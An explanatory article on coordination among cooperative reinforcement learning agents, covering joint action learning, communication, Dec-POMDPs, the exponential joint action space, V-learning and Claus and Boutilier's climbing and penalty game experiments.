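# Coordination among learning agents: communication versus joint action modelling

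## Learning agents, joint actions and the problem of coordination

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is any program that observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It may steer a warehouse robot, control traffic lights or play a character in a video game. In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward, so no agent gains by working against another. The team can still fail, because the best action for one agent often depends on what the others do at the same moment. Coordination is the problem of getting the agents to choose actions that work well together.

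To coordinate learning agents, designers can let them exchange messages before each chooses its own action (communication), or have them learn the value of combinations of actions (joint action modelling). Both approaches build on methods that researchers first developed for a single learner.

### Learning from reward

At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′*. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

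Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes *a* in *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions *a′* available to the agent in the new state. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Suppose an entry is 4, the reward is 1, the highest entry for the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the gap is 6, and the entry rises to 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6.

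The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes explores by trying another. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the entries converge to the true values under mild conditions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives these conditions as proper exploration and a learning rate that shrinks over time. When every step presents the same situation, there is no next state to look ahead to, so the rule reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ], a running average of each action's rewards.

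The guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning, because each agent is part of the other's environment and changes its behaviour as it learns. An action that once brought a high reward may later bring a low one, even if nothing else in the environment has changed.

### A game with two right answers

A joint action is one action for each agent, taken at the same moment and treated as a single combined choice. The set of all of them is the joint action space, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The smallest interesting case has two agents with two actions each. They choose A or B without seeing each other's choice, and the team earns 10 if they match and nothing if they do not:

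| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 10 |

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest possible reward given what the other agents are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others. In a team game, this means that no agent can raise the shared reward by changing its own policy alone. The best joint action is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may give the team a lower reward than the best joint action. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists three equilibria in the matching game: both agents play A, both play B, or each flips a fair coin.

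The coin-flipping equilibrium has an expected reward of 5, half of what is available. Each of the four cells comes up a quarter of the time, and two of them give a reward of 10. It is an equilibrium because an agent whose partner flips a coin will match half the time whatever it does, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

Two agents can fail to coordinate even if they share a goal, know the payoffs exactly, calculate without error, and know that the other does too. Agent 1 concludes that it should play whatever agent 2 plays, agent 2 concludes that it should play whatever agent 1 plays, and the payoff table gives them no reason to choose A over B because matching on either is equally good. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, point out that the problem depends on this tie. If matching on A had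 a higher payoff than matching on B, one would expect both agents to play A.

Experience does not automatically supply that reason either. Suppose each agent learns values for its own two actions while both explore at random. When agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays A half the time, so agent 1's estimate for A settles around 5. The same happens with its estimate for B and with both of agent 2's estimates. Claus and Boutilier note that chance will leave each estimate slightly off. Each agent may therefore come to prefer one action, but nothing makes them both prefer the same one.

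Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, distinguish between identifying the game, which means learning the rewards for its joint actions, and learning to play it. The two perfectly informed agents above have finished the first task but are stuck on the second.

### Communication, convention and learning

In 1996 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier named three ways for agents to settle on one of several equally good joint actions, and this division is still a convenient way to organize the subject.

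One way to coordinate is to communicate. Agent 1 sends a message that it will play A, and agent 2 then plays A too. This works if the message arrives in time, means the same to both agents and commits the sender to its choice. The agents also need to speak in some order. If one announces A and the other announces B at the same time, and each then switches to the other's choice, their actions still differ.

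Another is convention, a rule that all agents share in advance. The rule "When several joint actions are equally good, take the first in alphabetical order" solves the matching game without any messages. But someone must set the rule beforehand, and all agents must agree on which joint actions are tied. If one agent estimates A,A at 9.9 and B,B at 10 while the other estimates the reverse, neither sees a tie, so the rule does not apply and they choose different actions.

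The remaining way is to learn through repeated play with the same partners. In fictitious play, a simple scheme, each agent counts how often the other has used each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities and plays a best response. If agent 2 has played A three times and B once, agent 1 expects a payoff of 7.5 from A and 2.5 from B, so it plays A. Claus and Boutilier report that in cooperative games of this sort the process reaches an equilibrium as long as agents choose at random between equally good responses. Agents that reach an equilibrium stay there, they report, because every further match strengthens the beliefs that led to it. Agents can therefore learn a convention that nobody supplied, but they fail to match at times while learning it, and in this form of learning each agent must know the payoffs and see what the other did.

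Joint action modelling does a different job from these three, which is to identify the combinations of actions worth agreeing on. A learner that models joint actions keeps one value for each cell of the table (10, 0, 0 and 10), so it knows that A is good with A and worthless with B. A learner that tracks only its own actions has two values near 5. The joint values still leave the two best cells tied. If one central learner chooses for both agents, the tie is harmless, because the learner picks either of the best cells and assigns each agent its action. If two agents each hold a copy of the values and choose separately, they still need a message, a convention or a shared history to land in the same cell. The best combinations are easy to identify in a two-by-two table, but in a large team identifying them may be harder than agreeing on one.

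### When the agents see different things

So far both agents have faced the same situation and known it, but this is not true of most teams. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task in which agents move over a grid collecting items, some of which take two agents acting together. In one version, each agent sees only the squares around it. An agent may stand beside an item that needs two agents while its partner, out of range, does not know the item exists. This is called partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the state. Memory then matters, because an item that has dropped out of view is still there, and a sensible policy depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions.

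The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words: the world is in some state that no agent need see in full. All agents act at once, each on the basis of its own history. Their joint action changes the state, with some element of chance, and earns one reward for the whole team. Each agent then receives its own observation, and the cycle repeats. Formally the model is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where

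- I is the set of *n* agents;
- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent *i*, so that a joint action is **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- R(s, **a**) is the team's reward for taking **a** in *s*;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent *i* can receive;
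- O(**a**, s′, **o**) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** = (o₁, …, oₙ) after **a** has led to *s′*;
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the process ends, and γ is the discount factor. Most applications need only one of the two.

The matching game is the special case with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

The transition function T and the reward R depend on the whole joint action, but each agent *i* chooses its own action using a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of that action given the agent's own history hᵢ. The probability of a joint action is the product of these separate probabilities, and a team policy of this form is called a factorised policy. In the matching game, a factorised policy cannot put half the probability on A,A and half on B,B, because two separate fair coin flips spread it evenly over all four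 cells. The agents could achieve that split if they both saw the same coin flip. A team that only wants the highest expected reward doesn't need a shared coin, since both agents can always play A. Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal deterministic joint policy, as Amato notes, but finding it is hard.

A small example shows how hard this is. An agent with two actions and two possible observations, acting for three steps, may face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. A policy must name an action for each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies, and two such agents have 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 histories and more than two billion policies, and the pair has over four billion billion joint policies. This growth comes from the histories, and it occurs even with two agents and two actions. Better methods avoid checking every joint policy, but they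 still scale badly in the worst case because finding the optimal joint policy is NEXP-complete, which Amato glosses as essentially doubly exponential.

### Training together, acting apart

The restriction to local histories applies while the agents are at work. It need not apply while they learn. Researchers sort methods by what information is available in each phase:

- In centralised training and execution, one controller gathers every agent's observations and issues every agent's action. It needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the team operates.
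- In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns and acts from its own experience alone.
- In centralised training for decentralised execution, the agents may use any shared information during training, such as the true state of a simulator or each other's policies, and must then act on their own observations.

The last arrangement, centralized training for decentralized execution, is the most common. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces it to economists and control theorists who, from the 1950s on, planned for a whole team and then gave each member its part. Amato also notes that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is present in training but missing in execution.

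The matching game is much easier when the agents train together, because the training process can make both policies choose A before the agents have to act on their own. If all agents see the full state, the same approach works for larger problems. Each agent carries a copy of one joint policy, looks up the joint action for the current state and performs its own part. This fails under partial observability, because agents that see different things look up different entries. During execution, an agent cannot follow a plan that depends on what only its partner has seen, unless its partner tells it.

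The model can represent messages without being extended. Albrecht and colleagues split each agent's action into two parts, one that affects the environment and one that is a message. The message does not change the state but appears in the other agents' next observations, although a poor channel may garble or lose it. Agents can use messages to share what they have seen or what they intend to do. A learning agent does not know at first what any message means and must learn this by trial and error, both as sender and as receiver.

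If the channel is perfect and free, and every agent sends everything it observes at every step, all agents share one history. Amato describes the result as a multi-agent POMDP, which a designer can treat as a problem for a single decision-maker whose actions are the joint actions. Sharing observations does not reduce the number of joint actions. Some agent, or all of them, must still work out which combination is best given what everyone now knows, and if several are equally good, they must all settle on the same one. Which parts of joint choice can messages replace, and which still require values for combinations of actions?

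## Why the number of joint actions defeats direct learning

A team of *n* agents with *m* actions each has mⁿ joint actions. The usual argument against learning a value for each of them has three steps:

- The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.
- A learner that values joint actions must store a value for each one, search through them for the best, and try them often enough to estimate what they are worth.
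- Direct joint learning therefore fails for all but small teams.

Carmona and Laurière (2026) point out in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that a full table of values has |S| × mⁿ entries, where |S| is the number of states, n is the number of agents, and m is the number of actions available to each agent. They regard this as a major obstacle in traffic control and robot swarms, where hundreds or thousands of agents interact.

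The table below compares the number of joint actions with the number of values that independent learners would keep, assuming five actions per agent. An independent learner values only its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

| Agents | Joint actions (values per state for a joint learner) | Values per state for independent learners, all agents together |
|---|---|---|
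| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 |

A large number of joint actions makes storage, search and gathering experience harder for the learner. These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Storage

At four bytes per value, the table for ten agents takes 39 megabytes for each state of the environment. With 10,000 states, it takes about 390 gigabytes. For twenty agents, a single state takes 381 terabytes.

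A neural network can replace the table by taking the state and a joint action as input and returning one estimated value. If each of ten agents has five actions, 50 inputs can encode the joint action, with a 1 for each chosen action and a 0 for every other. Connecting these inputs to a layer of 200 units takes 10,000 weights. This works only if the joint action is an input. Many networks for single-agent Q-learning take only the state as input and return one value for every action. For the ten agents, such a network would have 9,765,625 outputs, and connecting them to a layer of 200 units would take nearly two billion weights.

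The smaller network works only if the values follow some pattern. There are 2 to the power 9,765,625 ways to fill the table with zeros and ones, but 10,000 weights of 32 bits each have at most 2 to the power 320,000 settings, so such networks cannot represent most of these tables. Practical tasks seldom produce such arbitrary tables. If two robots collide whenever they enter the same doorway, whatever the other eight are doing, a network can learn this once for all combinations of the others' actions. Networks therefore often avoid the serious storage problem that tables face. Carmona and Laurière accept this but add that exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate may still take a great deal of data and computation.

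### Search

Even with a network that returns the value of any joint action, the learner still has to find the joint action with the highest value. It needs this greedy joint action to act well, and Q-learning needs the highest value in the new state for every update. With ten agents and five actions each, a full search means 9,765,625 evaluations of the network. At a million evaluations per second, each decision and each update takes about ten seconds with ten agents and three years with twenty.

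If nothing is known about the value function in advance, an exact method must check every joint action to find the best one, because the values already observed cannot rule out a higher value for an unchecked action.

A short description of the values doesn't guarantee an easy search either. Suppose each agent sets a switch to on or off, and the team earns one point for each condition it satisfies, such as "agent 1 is on, or agent 4 is off, or agent 7 is on". The list of conditions may fit on a page, and anyone can quickly score a given setting of the switches. But finding the best setting is the MAX-3-SAT problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, note that finding the joint action with the highest total payoff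 is also NP-hard in many games with short descriptions, including scheduling and congestion games. This hardness applies to teams too, because giving every agent the total payoff turns such a game into a team game.

A learner can reduce the computation by changing one agent's action at a time and keeping any improvement. For ten agents with five actions each, one round of this search takes 40 evaluations. The search stops when no single change helps, and the joint action it has reached may be far from the best one. Exact search becomes feasible for larger teams if the value function is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents, as in coordination graphs.

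### Experience

Storage and search use computer time, whereas experience requires the team to act, in a simulator or in the world. Suppose that only one of the N = mⁿ joint actions earns a reward, and that the learner tries them in random order without repeating any. The paying joint action is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to N, so the average number of trials needed to find it is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2 = (mⁿ + 1) / 2.

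Ten agents with five actions each need an average of 4,882,813 trials to find the one rewarded joint action if they try each combination once. At one trial per second, this takes about 57 days. For twenty agents, it takes about 1.5 million years. If every joint action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, no other order of trials is faster on average, because a failed trial rules out only the combination tried.

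Independent learners and agents that exchange messages face the same long search, so keeping joint values is not its cause. Ten agents that each pick actions at random will sometimes repeat a combination, and they need 9,765,625 trials on average to find the rewarded one. If they agree to work through a common list, they avoid repeats and halve that number. Coordinating their exploration cannot reduce it further, because no agent has any information about the rewarded combination to share.

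The number of trials needed depends on how the reward is structured. Suppose the team instead earns one point for each agent that picks its own right action. A learner can start from any joint action, change one agent's action at a time and watch the score. With 10 agents and four alternative actions for each, it finds the best of the 9,765,625 joint actions in at most 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 trials. The size of the joint action space therefore determines how much experience is needed in the worst case, but a particular task may need far less.

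### Learning without values for joint actions

Researchers call this exponential growth in the experience needed for learning the "curse of multiagents". They usually study it in Markov games, in which every agent sees the full state and has its own reward. A team is the special case in which all agents have the same reward. An episode lasts H steps, and an algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes or simulator samples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

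For games with many players, the best earlier guarantee grew in proportion to the number of joint actions. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removed this factor by not learning values for actions. Each agent stores only V-values, which estimate the reward still to come from a given state at a given step. With S states and H steps, each agent has H × S V-values, however many agents there are.

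V-learning agents have no action values, so they choose actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among a few actions when the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. Such an algorithm guarantees low regret, which means that over time the learner does almost as well as if it had always played the best single action in hindsight. The guarantee holds even if an opponent sets the losses, so it also holds when the losses change because other agents are learning.

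Each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm for every state *s* and step *h*. When the team reaches *s* at step *h*, each agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from its current policy for that state and step, then observes its own reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
2. It updates its V-value by the rule V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) + β ]. Here V(s′) is the value of the next state at the next step, and β is a bonus that encourages exploration. On the *t*-th visit the learning rate is α = (H + 1)/(H + t).
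3. It gives the bandit algorithm its action and the loss (H − r − V(s′))/H, and receives an updated policy for that state and step.

No agent needs to observe what the others did. Each agent needs to compare only its own actions, so the amount of experience it needs depends on the number of those actions.

At the start of an episode, the agents pick a random moment from training, and at each step they play the policies they had at some earlier visit to the current state, rather than their final policies. All of them must pick the same moments, so they share one random seed. Jin and colleagues point out that sharing the seed takes one round of communication before execution, while training needs none.

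The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions, or over joint policies in a game with several steps. No agent can raise its expected reward by deciding in advance to play its own strategy while the others follow the distribution. Low regret leads to such an equilibrium almost directly, because if no agent would have done much better with one fixed action against the others' recorded play, no agent gains much by opting out when the team replays that record. In the matching game, a shared coin flip between A,A and B,B is such an equilibrium.

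Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning reaches an approximate equilibrium in Õ(H⁵SA/ε²) episodes. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, A is the size of the largest single action set, and ε is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For ten agents with five actions each, A is 5, while the earlier guarantee had a factor of 9,765,625. Adding an eleventh such agent would multiply the number of joint actions by five but change the new bound only through a logarithm. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, so the dependence on A cannot be improved.

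The same approach also reaches correlated equilibria, which are stricter: no agent gains by switching actions, even after seeing the action the distribution assigns to it. The bound then grows with A² instead of A. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games ...*, independently proved the same bound for coarse correlated equilibria and one larger by a factor of H for correlated equilibria.

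These results treat the number of states, S, as given, but S can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten robots on a grid of 100 squares have 100¹⁰ possible arrangements if they may share squares. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) replaces the table of states with a linear formula for each agent, based on *d* features of the state and of that agent's own action. The resulting bound is polynomial in the number of agents and depends only logarithmically on A. It holds only if the linear formula fits the game for all the policies the algorithm considers, which is a strong assumption. All of this work also assumes that every agent sees the state. Planning is hard even for two agents when they see different things.

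### When the simulator may be wrong

Until recently, it was unclear whether the joint action factor could also be removed when agents must guard against errors in their simulator. In a distributionally robust game, each agent judges a policy by its worst-case reward over all environments close to the simulated one. The standard version has a separate range of possible errors for each combination of state and joint action.

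Planning for the worst case breaks the averaging that V-learning relies on. Wang (2026) gives a small example in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two possible next states are worth 0 and 1 to an agent, and two equally likely joint actions lead to one state each. The agent allows for an error that moves up to half of the probability to another state. Its worst-case value is 0 after one joint action and 1/2 after the other, which averages to 1/4. If the agent averages over the joint actions first, each state has probability 1/2, and the worst-case value is 0. A learner that sees one next state at a time therefore cannot recover the correct value of 1/4 by averaging.

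An earlier algorithm dealt with this by estimating the outcome of every joint action separately, which brought back the exponential factor. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) avoids that factor by changing the model so that each agent guards against errors in the environment only after averaging over what the others do. The resulting bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 for the ten agents.

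Wang's result keeps the standard model. After the agents choose a joint action, the algorithm draws a batch of next states from the simulator for that joint action alone, and every agent computes its worst case from the same batch. For a batch of size *b*, the average of these estimates is off by at most the range of the future values divided by 2√b, however many states or joint actions there are. This learning step never builds a table of joint actions. The algorithm reaches a robust coarse correlated equilibrium with Õ(SAH⁵D⁴/ε⁴) samples, where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, and ρ is the smallest error any agent allows for. The result assumes the learner knows the rewards and can query the simulator at any state and joint action.

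Removing the exponential factor raises the other terms. The earlier bound for the same model was Õ(SH³D × mⁿ/ε²), so the new one is smaller only if mⁿ/A is greater than H²D³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If H = 10, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, then D = 5 and the threshold is 1,250,000. Ten agents with five actions each give a ratio of 1,953,125, so the new bound is smaller. With nine agents the ratio is 390,625, and estimating every joint action separately still has the better guarantee.

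### Equilibria without a shared seed

V-learning's final policy relies on a random seed that all agents share. If each agent must instead choose independently, the team's policy is factorised, and the corresponding equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In general games, this change makes learning exponentially harder.

The proofs count queries, in each of which the algorithm submits a joint action and receives every player's exact payoff. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) proved that in some games with *n* players and two actions each, finding an approximate equilibrium takes a number of queries exponential in *n*, even for randomized algorithms. This result was for a strict kind of approximate equilibrium, in which players use only actions that are close to their best. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein,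 2016) extended it to ordinary approximate equilibria, in which each player's overall payoff is within a fixed distance of the best it could get.

For approximate correlated equilibria, by contrast, *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016) reports that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Babichenko calls it surprising that even a polynomial number of queries is enough, because the algorithm then sees only a tiny fraction of the payoffs.

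Letting agents exchange messages does not remove the difficulty. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that players who each know only their own payoffs must exchange an exponential amount of information to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily.

These lower bounds describe growth in large games and give little guidance for small ones. In Babichenko's theorem for two actions, the number of queries grows like 2 to the power *n*/22,170, which is barely above 1 for ten players. More importantly, the hard games behind these bounds give players different payoffs. Teams, whose members share one reward, are an exception, as Song and colleagues show with a simple algorithm. One agent at a time learns the best policy it can while the others keep theirs fixed. After each agent has had a turn, the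 team adopts the single change that raised the reward most, then repeats the process. The algorithm stops when no agent's estimated gain exceeds ε/2.

Every change the team adopts raises the shared reward, which has an upper limit, so the process must end. For small ε, the number of episodes grows with the sum of the agents' action counts and with 1/ε³. The agents end up with deterministic policies, so they need neither a joint table nor a shared seed.

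### An equilibrium can be worthless

None of these guarantees ensures a good outcome for the team. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and nothing otherwise. B,B is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone gets nothing, but it yields only a tenth of the best payoff. Song and colleagues' algorithm stops immediately if it starts there. Lowering the payoff for B,B toward zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the full 10.

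In the game with a single rewarded joint action, an equilibrium can be easy to learn even though the best outcome is hard to find. With ten agents and five actions each, 40 joint actions have exactly one agent choosing the wrong action, and that agent could reach the rewarded joint action by changing its own choice. In 9,765,584 others, at least two agents are wrong, so no agent can gain by changing its action alone. Each of these joint actions is therefore a Nash equilibrium with a reward of zero.

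V-learning starts with all agents choosing at random. If the rewarded combination is worth 1, random play yields about 0.0000001 on average. An agent that always played its correct action while the others stayed random would gain only about 0.0000004. Random play is therefore an approximate equilibrium for any ordinary choice of ε, before the agents have learned anything. Setting ε below that gain would rule it out, but the factor 1/ε² in the bound would then be about six trillion, far more than the 4.9 million trials that trying every combination takes on average.

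The argument that mⁿ joint actions are too many to learn directly therefore holds for a learner that must find the best joint action in any possible game, but not for one that only has to reach an equilibrium.

Finding a better equilibrium is also hard in general. Barman and Ligett prove that, for games with short descriptions, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. They start with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a target total payoff T. They split the total payoff equally among the *n* players and let each player opt out as an extra action. A player who opts out alone gets T/n, and the others get nothing. If several opt out, each gets a small payoff and the rest get nothing.

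In this game, everyone opting out is the worst equilibrium. A better one exists only if some joint action in the original game reaches T, because otherwise players would prefer to opt out. An algorithm that finds a better equilibrium would therefore solve the original hard problem. This proof does not show that finding a better equilibrium is hard for a team, because the new game is not a team game: a player who opts out alone gets a reward while the others get none. Finding a team's best joint action is still NP-hard, as the example of the switches showed.

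Barman and Ligett also give an efficient algorithm for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of all firms in a market. The algorithm finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with a total payoff close to the best possible.

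## What agents gain by learning the value of joint actions

A team can settle on an equilibrium that earns only a fraction of the reward from its best joint action. Agents that know only the average reward of their own actions may never notice, whereas agents that know the value of each joint action can see that a better combination exists. But in experiments this knowledge has often made little difference, because the agents averaged the joint action values into a single value for each of their own actions before choosing.

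### Independent, joint action and central learners

In a repeated game with a single state, what a learner records after each round determines which values it can estimate:

- An independent learner records its own action aᵢ and the reward *r*. It keeps one value Q(aᵢ) for each of its own actions.
- A joint action learner records the whole joint action **a** and the reward, so it must be able to see what the others did. It keeps a value Q(**a**) for each joint action, along with beliefs about how often each of the other agents uses each of its actions.
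- A central learner keeps a single set of values Q(**a**) for the whole team. In its standard form it picks the greedy joint action and tells each agent its part.

A joint action learner controls only one agent, so it has to turn its joint values into a value for each of its own actions. Claus and Boutilier use this formula:

EV(aᵢ) = Σ Q(a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) · Π Prᵢ(aⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and the product runs over the other agents *j*. Prᵢ(aⱼ) is the share of past rounds in which agent *i* saw agent *j* play aⱼ, as in fictitious play. If agent 1 believes that agent 2 plays A 80% of the time and agent 3 plays A 50% of the time, it weights the case where both play A by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the others' choices are uncorrelated. Claus and Boutilier doubt this assumption, because agents that keep adjusting their beliefs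 about each other often come to make correlated choices.

The agent then uses these expected values just as an independent learner uses its Q-values. In the experiments, both kinds of learner used Boltzmann exploration, which picks action *a* with probability

e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(a′)/T)

The sum is over all the agent's actions a′. A joint action learner uses EV instead of Q. The temperature T starts high, which makes choices nearly random, and falls over time. If an agent has two actions with values of 7.5 and 2.5, it picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 5 and 99% of the time at T = 1.

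Claus and Boutilier first compared the two kinds of learner on the matching game, in which a team earns 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly and settled on each of the two equilibria about half the time. They succeed where purely random explorers fail because they favour the action that looks better as they explore. Once one agent chooses A slightly more often, A's expected reward also rises for its partner. Joint action learners were only slightly more likely to match after the same number of rounds.

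### Penalties that hide the best joint action

A failed match costs nothing in that game except the missed reward. The penalty game adds a real cost, *k*, which is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner that plays each action a third of the time, A and C both average (10 + *k*)/3, where *k* is the penalty, while B averages 2/3. B therefore looks best when *k* is below −8. At *k* = −100, A and C average −30. Both agents then start to choose B more often, which gives each other more reason to keep choosing it. Claus and Boutilier ran joint action learners 100 times with penalties between 0 and −100. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached a reward of 10, and independent learners followed the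 same general pattern.

The climbing game is harder still, because it has only one best joint action and surrounds it with worse outcomes. The last column and the last row give each action's average against a partner that plays at random:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Average for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
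| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **Average for agent 2** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is A,A, with a reward of 11. But an agent that tries A while its partner explores at random gets (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 on average. C has the highest average reward for both agents, so they start by playing C,C, which gives a reward of 5.

The agents do not stay at C,C, because it is not an equilibrium. While agent 2 keeps playing C, agent 1 can earn 6 by switching to B. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 7 by also switching to B. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb from 5 to 6 to 7, ending at B,B, over about 2,500 rounds. From there, the team loses 30 if one agent tries A alone. The team can go straight from 7 to 11 only if both agents switch to A in the same round.

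*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this problem relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their own actions in it yield higher rewards when the partner acts arbitrarily. Researchers still test for it with the climbing game, as in *QSIM* (2026).

Claus and Boutilier also give a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner. The agents almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, they keep trying every action, and their exploration gradually fades. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. It also guarantees little about speed, because each later change of plan takes longer as exploration fades.

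### Why knowing the joint values helped so little

Joint action learners and independent learners behave almost alike in the climbing game, although after enough rounds a joint action learner has learned the payoffs of all nine joint actions, including the highest, 11, while an independent learner has learned only the average payoff of each of its own three actions.

The independent learner values A at the average reward it received when it played A, which depends on what its partner did at those times. The joint action learner records the payoffs separately from how often its partner plays each action, then uses those frequencies to compute a weighted average of the payoffs. If the partner has played each action equally often, both learners value A at about −6.33. Claus and Boutilier conclude that the joint action learner has better information, but its rule for choosing actions cannot exploit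 that information.

An agent prefers A only if it is already confident that its partner will play A. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 plays A with probability *p* and otherwise plays B. Then A is worth 11*p* − 30(1 − *p*) to agent 1 and C is worth 0, so A is better only if *p* is above 30/41, about 73%. For agent 2, the same calculation gives 36/47, about 77%. If each agent waits to be that confident in the other before playing A, neither will become confident enough.

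One agent could try to lead the other out of the trap. Say agent 2 has played B for 100 rounds and now switches to A for good:

1. For the first 24 rounds agent 1 still plays B, and the team gets −30 each time.
2. Agent 1 then retreats to C, where the reward is 0, and stays there for 249 rounds.
3. After seeing A 273 times, agent 1 finally switches to A, and the team earns 11 per round.

Compared with staying at B,B, the manoeuvre loses 2,631 points in total. It then gains 4 points per round, so the agents need another 658 rounds to make up the loss. The longer they have played B, the larger the loss.

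The team loses much less reward from leading when agent 1 has a shorter memory. If agent 1 judges its partner by only the last ten rounds, it switches to A after eight rounds, and the team makes up the lost reward in another 29. Claus and Boutilier mention that limited histories were of considerable practical value in their early experiments, though they do not report the results.

### Optimistic exploration

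An agent that knows the joint values can also judge an action by its best possible outcome. For each of its own actions, it looks up the highest joint value that includes that action, written MaxQ(aᵢ). In the climbing game, MaxQ is 11 for A, 7 for B and at most 6 for C, so A comes first for both agents. Claus and Boutilier tried three versions of this idea:

- **Optimistic:** use MaxQ(aᵢ) as the value of the action.
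- **Weighted optimistic:** multiply MaxQ(aᵢ) by the probability that the others will play their matching parts, according to the agent's beliefs.
- **Combined:** use ρ · MaxQ(aᵢ) + (1 − ρ) · EV(aᵢ), with ρ = 0.5 in the experiment.

In the penalty game with k = −10, ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes led to a reward of 10 and sometimes to 2. The purely optimistic rule did badly because actions A and C both have a MaxQ of 10 and nothing makes the agents pick the same one. The weighted and combined rules both reached an optimal equilibrium every time, and the combined rule also earned more while learning.

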